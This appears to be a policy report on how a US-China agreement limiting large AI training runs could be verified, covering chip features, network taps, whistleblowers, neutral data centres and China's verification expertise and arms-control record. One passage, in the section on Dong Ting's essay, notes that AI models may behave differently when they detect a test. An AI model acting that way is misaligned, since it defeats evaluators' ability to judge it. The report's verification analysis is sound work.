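A company could also disguise training as something else. It could plausibly claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on running a popular chatbot, though not on weather simulations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors physically limit the connections between chips so that, for instance, a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the constant updates that chips exchange during large-scale training. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code, though they would need access to the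 building.

The last option is to hide the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single site with 29,000 chips would be well above that limit, but dividing them equally among three sites would put each site just below it.

Public information would not reliably fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, located facilities holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but the run in this example needs only about 0.14 percent of the world's chips.

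Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous runs became smaller. New chips are easier to control because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

Training runs will probably become smaller, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold could work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

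### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle let inspectors answer all four of their questions. They recommend using several at once, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat them all.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | How it protects secrets | Maturity at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models on the chip | Signed certificates of what the chip did | Encryption; only agreed programs can read the data | Basic features on sale; unproven against governments | Attackers or the chip's designer may defeat them |
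| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | A match or mismatch with the declared work | Analysis on secured computers that release only the result | Small pilots | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | An estimate of total computing | Sensors do not read code or data; reruns take place on secured computers | Research | Large margins of error |
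| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Confidential reports of violations | Agreed limits on what employees may reveal | Could start quickly | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees' answers | Contradictions and admissions | Agreed, narrow questions | Could start quickly | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A government's own judgement | It doesn't, beyond the target's own security | In use, with unclear effectiveness against AI violations | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

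**Security features in chips.** The approach relies on two features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could keep a record of what the chip does. Confidential computing encrypts data so that only a program both sides have approved can use it. The British AI safety institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

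Those tests did not have to withstand a hostile government. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features in leading chip companies' products, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's technology in 2024. Replacing chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliant training among the mechanisms that treaty proposals need but that do not yet exist in a good enough form.

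**Network taps and sensors.** A tap copies some of the data that passes between machines so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared work. They can take only samples, because a link between servers can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Sensors are simpler, but a power meter shows how hard a chip is working without identifying the task. To calculate the number of operations from a power reading, inspectors must know how efficient the chip is at that kind of work.

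Taps made the most visible progress in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a set of H100 servers at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The proposal does not cover undeclared sites, which it leaves to other methods.

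These experiments are useful, but a rack is a very small part of a data centre with 29,000 chips. Amodo and Lucid also have an interest in seeing the field grow. Shih and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

Many people work on large AI projects and could act as witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control, where the employees could check their company's declarations and point out anything false. Because the visits would be routine, they would not mark anyone out as an informer.

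Protecting whistleblowers would be hardest when a government was behind the violation, which is also when it would matter most. The employer and the police would be on the same side, and a whistleblower might need asylum. AI systems are also taking over more of the work, so a secret project may soon need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

The three approaches that rely on people would be the quickest to set up. Inspectors could also start counting chips without new technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out, if governments let them in. In December 2026 an agreement would have had to rely mainly on these methods, with taps and sensors added as they became reliable.

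### A data centre that both sides trust

Several of the six approaches require a computer that can examine one side's secrets on behalf of the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, propose that the parties build a neutral data centre for this purpose. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. As a company trains a model, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings calculated from the data, code and model, which reveal nothing about them.
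2. The inspectors keep the strings and later ask for the material behind some of them.
3. The company sends that material, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. The centre recalculates the strings, which will match only if the company has not changed anything.
4. The centre reruns part of the training or carries out the inspectors' own tests, which can remain secret from the company. It releases only the results.

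Either confidential computing or new network hardware could produce the strings. Harack and colleagues think simple devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. They judge that rules for computing in data centres could not be verified when they wrote, but could be after five years of serious effort.

The two sides could trust the building for different reasons. In a similar plan by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors can rely on the results because they supply and guard the computers. The inspected country controls what leaves the room, if necessary by blocking radio signals and searching people at the door. If the only permitted output is "pass" or "fail", even a test designed to steal secrets can reveal very little.

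A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs could eventually let a company prove that it had run the declared program without handing over the material or showing anyone its model. They were not yet practical for this purpose in 2026, so the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on repeated calculations and physical monitoring until they are.

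Nobody has built the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say research is still needed to produce a realistic plan for one, and the parties would also have to agree on where to put it.

### What is different about China

Some Chinese data centres run on Huawei chips, whose internal design foreigners do not know. If the chips were twice as fast as Huawei said, about 14,500 of them could complete the run in 100 days, and inspectors who relied on the official figure would think this impossible. To check the speed, inspectors could compare the chips' performance with that of familiar chips. To look for hidden functions, they could take a sample of chips apart and photograph them layer by layer, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process would destroy it.

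Reruns would also be harder. Inspectors would want to repeat a calculation on the same kind of chip, but a Huawei chip could contain a hidden function that falsified the result. The Chinese company could rewrite its code for other chips, though the results might then match only approximately. Inspectors could also simulate a Huawei chip on hardware they trust. An expert Baker and colleagues interviewed thought this would take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

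Huawei has built or planned its own form of confidential computing, but American inspectors would have little reason to believe its certificates. Devices outside the chips are more promising because they do not rely on the chip to report accurately. But inspectors would need to know how efficient a chip was to interpret its power readings well, and Huawei would know that much better than they would.

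Inspectors would understand smuggled Nvidia chips well enough, but the owners would not want to declare them. A Chinese company might hide such chips to protect its suppliers from American prosecutors, even if it had no intention of breaking the AI agreement. Inspectors who found the secret data centre would have to decide whether it was evidence of cheating. The United States could reduce the problem by promising not to use the declarations to enforce its export laws, but that would amount to an amnesty for smuggling, and it would be hard to win support for it in Washington.

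Export controls could also produce some of the necessary tools. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that could be in place within about a year and would show where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. To check a chip's location, for example, several servers can send it messages and time the replies, since a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

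If an American company designed such a feature, China would worry that it also reported the chip's location to American intelligence. Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working unless they received regular permission, which could let Washington shut down Chinese data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, but China would still have to believe that the chip contained no other way to shut it down.

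Safety tests face similar distrust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Like Sun Chenghao, Dong thinks cooperation can begin before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control.

The distrust on both sides is a strong reason to use simple devices outside the chips, such as taps and meters. These do not need the most advanced chipmaking, so the two countries could develop them jointly, as the Venice statement proposed for verification methods, and make them in older factories. Each country could then take random samples apart to check them.

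### The expertise needed

The field is small. An early workshop on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, according to nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A broader one in San Francisco in May 2026 attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, as *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports. To check the rule in this example, a country would need:

- chip designers and hardware security specialists, to look for hidden functions and judge whether someone could tamper with a device
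- cryptographers, to design the commitments and, eventually, practical zero-knowledge proofs
- data-centre engineers, to install taps and meters and notice a hidden cable or generator
- machine-learning engineers, to estimate how much computing a run needs and recognise a faked training record
- arms-control lawyers and experienced inspectors, to define a "run", negotiate access and decide what to do about ambiguous evidence

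Baker and colleagues say that computer security experience is especially useful, but even experts in that field told them that the problem differed from their usual work. A security engineer normally trusts someone, such as the chip's manufacturer or the data centre's operator. In treaty verification, a government may have ordered all of them to cheat together. A country can therefore have thousands of good cryptographers and chip designers but very few people who have worked on this problem.

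## Whether China has a community working on treaty verification

In early December 2026 mainland China had no recognisable community working on how to verify an AI agreement. A few Chinese scholars, most of them specialists in international relations, had started to write about the subject. Many Chinese scientists and engineers had skills that inspectors would need but were using them for other work, such as checking nuclear warheads or protecting cloud customers.

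*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 paper, describes AI verification as a research agenda that emerged only recently. Few people anywhere have worked on it for long, so a late start need not leave China far behind.

### A five-part test

One paper is not enough to show that China has a community working on treaty verification. To help governments design a verified limit on AI, researchers would need money, prototypes, colleagues who publish, an institution responsible for the subject, and access to the negotiators.

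| Part | What would count | Mainland China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Several people who write regularly about checking AI agreements | Partly: a few scholars, one joint paper and some essays |
| Institution | A body with public responsibility for the subject | No |
| Money | Grants or a budget for verification research | None known |
| Prototypes | Equipment or software that someone has tried out for this purpose | None known |
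| Line to negotiators | Researchers who can brief the officials in the talks | Probably for policy scholars; unclear for engineers |

This test is demanding even for the field outside China. That field would do well on publications, money and prototypes, but most of its members work at universities, non-profits and start-ups, and it is unclear how many have any contact with the Treasury officials who lead the US side of the talks.

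### The joint paper

The best evidence of a Chinese community is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. At least three of its 12 authors work in mainland China:

- **Lu Chuanying** is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University's School of Political Science and International Relations, in Shanghai.
- **Wang Dong** is a professor at Peking University's School of International Studies and executive director of its Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU).
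- **Zhang Xueyu** is a research assistant at Wang's institute.

All three work in international relations, and none is an engineer. The forum doesn't list the authors' affiliations, and it is unclear where Song Yuxin, the second author, works. Some of the technical knowledge probably came from foreign co-authors such as Sören Mindermann of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Shih and colleagues draw lessons from past cooperation and ask how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. An inspector could check "no training run above 10²⁶ operations without notice", but "no reckless training" is too vague. They discuss three approaches that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps or chip features under infrastructure.

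The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It is meant as preparation for a time when more capable AI may call for more ambitious measures, and it says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

The paper's framework seems to have come from the foreign side. Sabrina Shih, the first author, presented the same three approaches in Shanghai on 10 March 2026 as a visiting researcher at the Safe AI Forum. *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), an account by CGAIG, the Fudan University centre that co-hosted the event, names ten Chinese participants, whose listed posts are in international relations, law, public policy and cyberspace strategy. Lu opened the workshop with the hosts and moderated a session. The Chinese speakers in the session on international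 agreements talked about China's governance record and building consensus, not about how to check compliance with an agreement.

The Chinese authors may still have changed the paper substantially over the next eight months. Even if they did not, their names on it suggest that the authorities do not consider the subject forbidden.

Their earlier work covers broader subjects. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) see room for the two countries to cooperate on safety governance, international standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons. In *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (China's vision for global AI governance), Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2025) favour consultation and common security over technological confrontation. Lu is interested in verification but apparently does not believe that superintelligence is close. According to *China-US AGI Development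 Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu, 2026), Lu told the Shanghai Forum that predictions about artificial general intelligence were generally too optimistic.

### Verification before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has made the clearest Chinese argument for verification. In an August 2026 essay, Dong writes that "the order is wrong" in the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, since Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections rather than goodwill.

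Dong applies this to AI in two stages. Before a developer releases a model, outside testers would examine its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, the system would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, showing which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let an outsider confirm these facts without seeing the model's weights or data.

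Dong also thinks repeatable tests by third parties would make safety spending worth more to companies, because the companies could show customers and governments what the money had bought.

Dong acknowledges in the essay that governments would still argue about where to draw red lines and who supplied the test data. Dong also thinks arms control offers only limited guidance because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. Checks would therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, on the assumption that states will try to cheat.

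Much of the essay criticises Washington. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy, and therefore asks for evidence that neither country controls. Americans who doubt Chinese promises should want the same kind of evidence.

Dong's proposals would not be enough to enforce a limit on training, because they cover only models that a developer has submitted for testing or put into use. A government that trained a model in an undeclared data centre would not submit it for testing or publish its logs. Dong's essay is best read as a general case for verification that leaves most of the engineering to others.

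### Recognising each other's tests

Zhou Bowen's proposal in March 2026 was more practical. He called for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. Under such a system, CAICT might test whether a Chinese model could help someone design a pathogen, and a foreign regulator would accept the result without repeating the test. A few months earlier, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference had proposed cross-border evaluations of frontier AI under a framework centred on the United Nations.

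Mutual recognition depends on trusting the other country's testers, whereas a treaty inspector must consider that they might be lying. But both mutual recognition and treaty verification need agreed definitions of a dangerous ability and tests that produce the same result in Beijing and London.

Both also need proof that the model in use is the one the testers examined. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that researchers at the San Francisco verification workshop in May 2026 thought current methods could make this proof practical, and that companies would have commercial uses for it. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to carry out Zhou's idea could start with this problem and gain skills useful for a treaty.

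There is little sign yet that anyone has taken up the proposal. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days after Zhou spoke, do not include mutual recognition.

### Chinese-language work and missing authors

Chinese-language work on the subject is hard to count because researchers use two words for verification. Arms-control specialists write 核查, which suggests an inspector checking a declaration. Computer scientists usually write 验证, which covers confirming that a calculation is correct. A political scientist and a cryptographer could be working on different parts of the same problem without finding each other's papers, and foreign readers could easily miss both.

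Some Chinese scholars doubt that arms control is the right model for AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology leads to two mistakes. One is to stress that both are disruptive while ignoring how differently they work and cause harm. The other is to treat relations between China and the United States as a new Cold War, which leaves out the other countries and organisations that matter.

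Both criticisms have some force. Inspectors can weigh uranium, while anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes. But these are arguments against copying nuclear institutions, not against verifying compliance. An AI agreement that included many more countries and companies would need more verification.

Chinese institutions are largely absent from the main international reports. Harack and 26 colleagues wrote one of these reports, and none of CnAISDA's best-known leaders, such as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan or Zeng Yi, was among them. Scher and Thiergart, two researchers outside China, wrote another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is about working with rivals, but even its first 11 authors all belonged to Western institutions.

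These lists are evidence of separate networks rather than Chinese indifference. Authors tend to invite people they know, and an American researcher may hesitate to ask a Chinese laboratory about chip security. A few people work in both networks. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, for example, helped write both the paper on rivals and the joint paper of November 2026.

### No institution and no known budget

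No Chinese body is publicly responsible for AI verification. CnAISDA would be an obvious candidate, but it has no laboratory of its own, and Singer and colleagues found that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. TC260's working group writes standards for Chinese products, and CAICT tests models whose developers cooperate. Either could take on part of the work, though neither has a reason to look for hidden data centres.

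The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control may be the most natural place for work on treaty verification, though it would need to borrow technical staff.

Known funding goes to related subjects. In January 2026 Wang Dong's institute began a project on "AI guardrails" with Qiming Venture Partners, a venture capital firm. The project's first report surveyed AI governance around the world. iGCU's *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026) names four team members at a review meeting in June: Wang, Zhang Xueyu, another international relations scholar and a doctoral student in area studies. Computer scientists from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended as reviewers, so Wang at least knows whom to ask for technical help. The institute's account does not mention verification.

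The state has also funded research close to verification, through a National Social Science Fund grant for Su and Jia's work on the nuclear analogy. A Chinese political scientist could probably win a similar grant to study AI inspections, but a laboratory that wanted to build a network tap and test it by attacking it would need far more money.

Specialists outside China have more ways to move into verification work. After the San Francisco workshop, the organisers offered quick research grants, the American funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for new organisations, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. No one had announced a comparable programme in China for engineers who wanted to change fields.

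### Arms-control physicists

China's closest equivalent to AI verification is a small body of research on verifying nuclear warheads. A warhead inspector has to confirm that an object is a real weapon without learning how to build it. An AI inspector similarly has to confirm facts about a training run without learning the company's secrets.

Chinese physicists have worked on treaty verification for at least 25 years. In 2001 a team from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, built a system from a portable gamma-ray detector, two computers and a server. *模拟核弹头核查中能谱遮盖技术的概念研究* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2001) describes how the inspected country's software hid sensitive parts of the measurement before the inspectors saw it. The system could also reduce the result to a short message, such as "uranium warhead" or "not a nuclear warhead".

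The team tried it on mock warheads and found that it could identify their type while protecting their secrets. They admitted its main weakness, which is that inspectors may not believe data that the other side's software has edited. AI verification has the same problem whenever a company's own equipment produces the evidence.

More recent schemes avoid measuring the secrets. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, proposes one based on zero-knowledge proofs. Earlier zero-knowledge methods compared each warhead with a "golden" one that everyone accepted as real. But inspectors cannot be sure that the golden warhead is genuine, it may leak secrets, and it can be used to check only warheads of the same design.

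The proposed inspection would replace the golden warhead with a neural network:

1. The inspected country declares its nuclear material. Both sides simulate many real and fake warheads, use the results to train the network, and seal it.
2. The inspected country builds a plastic screen with 400 holes and fills 60 percent of them in a random pattern that it keeps secret.
3. The inspectors switch on a neutron source, which causes some of the uranium in the warhead to split and release more neutrons.
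4. Those neutrons scatter as they pass through the screen and reach 1,024 bubble detectors, which contain no electronics that could hide a spying device.
5. The network examines the scrambled pattern and answers "real" or "fake".

The physicists explain the logic with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end. A man who claims to know the password enters by either branch, unseen, and a woman outside then calls out which branch he must come back by. If he doesn't know the password, he has a one-in-two chance of having entered by the right branch, so his chance of succeeding 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536. Even after 16 successful rounds, she has learned nothing about the password itself.

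In their simulations, the simplified model of a real warhead contained 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One fake had uranium enriched to only 49 percent, and another was missing 4 kilograms of uranium. Both released noticeably fewer neutrons, and the screen did not conceal the difference.

The scheme is clever but far from a working inspection. Lyu and colleagues ran it only in simulation and give no error rate. They do not show that a fake's chance of passing halves with every test, so the odds from the tunnel do not carry over. The network also classifies loose pieces of uranium as a "real warhead" if they have the right mass and enrichment. The physicists count this as proof that the design stays secret, but it would let a country hand over scrap uranium and keep the weapon.

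*Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology Based on Physical Encryption* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a different system, also tested only in simulation. It could detect when an object's shape had changed slightly or when its uranium was enriched to 70 percent or less instead of 96 percent. It would be harder to fool with scrap, but because it responds to shape, it has to keep more information from leaking.

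None of these physicists was working on AI agreements. Lyu and colleagues write that their method could be useful in other fields but do not name any. Neutron sources and bubble detectors would be useless in a data centre, but the physicists' working habits would be more valuable there: assuming that the other side will cheat, letting one side choose at random what the other must show, and releasing only a one-word answer.

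### Cryptographers and engineers

Three other groups have relevant skills, but each would have to adapt them.

| Group | Usual problem | Possible use in an AI agreement | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographers | Proving to a customer that a remote neural network ran correctly | Proving that a company ran the program it declared | Proofs for large training runs as well as for answers from small models |
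| Confidential-computing engineers | Keeping data secret on somebody else's computer | Testing one country's model with another country's secret questions | Protection against a government that controls the building |
| Chip designers | Making faster or cheaper chips | Building taps and meters; judging a chip's real speed | Employers willing to let foreigners inspect their designs |

Cryptographers are probably the Chinese researchers whose work is closest to treaty verification. *VHENN*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. A customer could send encrypted data to a neural network and confirm that the answer was correct. Researchers at the same institute and at Hefei University of Technology also helped write a survey of the field, *Zero Knowledge Proof Meets Machine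 Learning in Verifiability*.

*PVOP*, published in a Chinese journal, describes a faster method for private and verifiable predictions. The method divides the work between two servers and assumes that they won't collude. That assumption is reasonable when two competing companies own the servers, but under a treaty, the protection would disappear if one government controlled both. The researchers tested the method on standard collections of small images, a tiny workload compared with that of a frontier model.

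Foreign cryptographers face the same problem of scale, but some have started to work directly on treaty questions. At the San Francisco workshop, groups including one from the University of Birmingham discussed proofs of how much computing a training run had used. A team in Beijing or Hefei could probably do similar work if someone requested and funded it.

China also has many people who are good at finding flaws in software. In early 2026, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability in the OpenClaw agent and helped patch it. People like them could test a proposed verification device by trying to break into it before either government relied on it.

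Chinese chip specialists may already have a motive to develop skills useful for treaty verification. CGAIG noted in May 2026 that conditions surrounding American chip sales had increased China's worries about tampering and backdoors. A specialist who can find a hidden function in an Nvidia chip could also examine a verification device from an American company, but might be much less free to help Americans examine a Huawei chip.

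### A line to the negotiators

Chinese policy scholars can probably get ideas about verification to officials. Lu and Dong both contributed to a June 2026 report that Tsinghua's security centre prepared with the new government dialogue in mind. The report's five essays, by Xiao and colleagues, cover AI safety, military uses and disinformation, but none is about verification. Lu compared the American and Chinese paths to artificial general intelligence, and Dong wrote about disinformation.

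Jia Qingguo, the director of Wang Dong's institute, sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body. Wei Kai of CAICT spoke at the launch of the guardrails project, according to iGCU (2026). Researchers could use these contacts to get a memo to an official, but the contacts don't show that anyone has asked for one.

The engineers' position is harder to judge. Physicists at a nuclear weapons laboratory must have contacts in the defence establishment, but trade officials have helped lead the AI talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* lists verification among the problems facing any agreement. If China again sends diplomats without technical experts, as it did to Geneva, its delegation will not be able to judge whether a proposed check would work.

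### What unpublished work could change

The Chinese government may have an unannounced verification programme. It had good reason to start one after the September 2026 summit, if only to avoid depending on American proposals. Huawei's engineers may have studied how foreign inspectors would examine their chips. Neither the government nor Huawei would be likely to publish the results.

Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of published Chinese work on AI verification. Warhead design is at least as sensitive as AI, and Chinese weapons scientists have published on warhead inspections since 2001. If a sizeable group had been working on AI verification for several years, it would probably have published some general papers on methods. A small programme that began in 2026 could easily have published nothing.

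China could have an institution, a budget or a prototype that outsiders don't know about, so the findings on those three are provisional. The finding on publications is firmer, though there may be more Chinese-language papers that use either of the Chinese words for verification.

A secret programme would also help only China. It could prepare Chinese negotiators to judge an American proposal or find its loopholes, but it could not produce methods that both countries trust, because foreign experts would have had no chance to test them. Developing such methods would take Chinese researchers whom foreigners can meet, and in December 2026 most of those researchers were scholars of international relations.

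## China's record with inspections and scientific exchange

International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times, and monitoring stations in China help detect nuclear tests around the world. But China keeps its nuclear arsenal closed to inspectors. Its weapons scientists worked with American colleagues on verification and related subjects for only about four years before the programme collapsed in 1999.

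### Chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare factories that handle certain chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). The government says China has declared more industrial sites and received more inspections than any other member.

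China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it can accept foreign inspectors. Hundreds of companies had to let inspectors into working factories at some risk to their trade secrets, and AI companies would have to do the same. But the number of inspections is high partly because China's chemical industry is large, and inspectors mostly went to sites that China had declared. Any member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, but none ever has. China's record therefore gives little idea of how it would treat inspectors looking for a hidden data centre.

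No inspectors check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. China supports a binding agreement to add verification, but it has not yet had to accept verification under one because the United States rejected a draft in 2001.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. China joined the agency in 1984 but did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, more than 20 years after it took effect. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and does not require those five to accept safeguards. China has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, as the other four have, but keeps its military sites closed to inspectors.

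China was slower to control what it sold abroad. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that in 1994 China was still helping Iran and Pakistan with nuclear technology, and that some of its exports were not under safeguards. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times, now considers China a valued member of the IAEA.

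American training contributed to the improvement. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn how to measure and account for nuclear material, and their group later built China's safeguards system.

### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced test, but has never ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until China, the United States and several other countries ratify it. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect tremors, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles.

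China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory but was slow to connect them. None had a link to Vienna until 2013, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*. The organisation certified the first station in December 2016, four more in 2017, and a sixth only in August 2025. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists four other stations as installed but not certified, and the formal agreement on the facilities as not yet concluded. Global Times (2025) reported that the organisation's head attended a ceremony in October 2025 to start certifying two of the four.

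The CTBTO's monitoring network cannot settle the most serious accusation against China. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The alleged explosion was equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT, whereas the CTBTO says its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The organisation found no sign of a test that day. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found no sign of one and concluded that China would have had to muffle the blast. Inspectors could visit the site if the test-ban treaty were in force.

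An AI agreement could produce the same kind of dispute. If inspectors could reliably detect only very large training runs, each government could accuse the other of smaller violations, and nobody could prove or disprove the charge.

In autumn 2026, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed the alleged test. CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The day before the denial, the United States held an event at the United Nations where it attacked the test ban as unverifiable.

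### Nuclear arms talks and the white paper

China has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Hecker puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 weapons, against roughly 5,200 for the United States and 5,450 for Russia. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

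China may have softened its position slightly. When Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said the same day that the Chinese were asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and the leaders' joint statement included no steps towards limits or inspections.

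In the 2025 white paper, the Chinese government says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. This position suits a government that wants to reveal little, but China also has a military reason for secrecy. A country with a small arsenal may need to hide its weapons so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) describes an argument by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University that China may become more willing to reduce nuclear risks as it grows confident that its weapons would survive. By the same logic, China might accept more monitoring of its AI industry once it no longer felt far behind.

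In the white paper's section on military AI, the government calls for human control of weapons, an international framework open to all countries, and no arms race, but it does not mention verification. Elsewhere in the paper, it supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on making nuclear material for weapons, so it has no general objection to verification. It may not have decided what it wants for AI.

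### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

The closest Chinese precedent for joint research on AI verification began with personal contacts. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with ties to China's weapons programme, visited Los Alamos in 1978. He later arranged for Americans to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, walked through the test tunnels and took rock samples home. Five more Americans, three of them with ties to intelligence work, visited in 1990. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what the visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons.

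In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the US Department of Energy refused. That October, while Hecker was visiting the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

The State Department approved a formal exchange in July 1994. Three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, worked mainly with the academy, whose physicists later built the warhead inspection system. The Chinese wanted to collaborate on basic science, but Washington limited the work mostly to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies supervised it. Each side contributed its own work, and the United States sent no money to China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by the manager of Sandia's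 China programmes.

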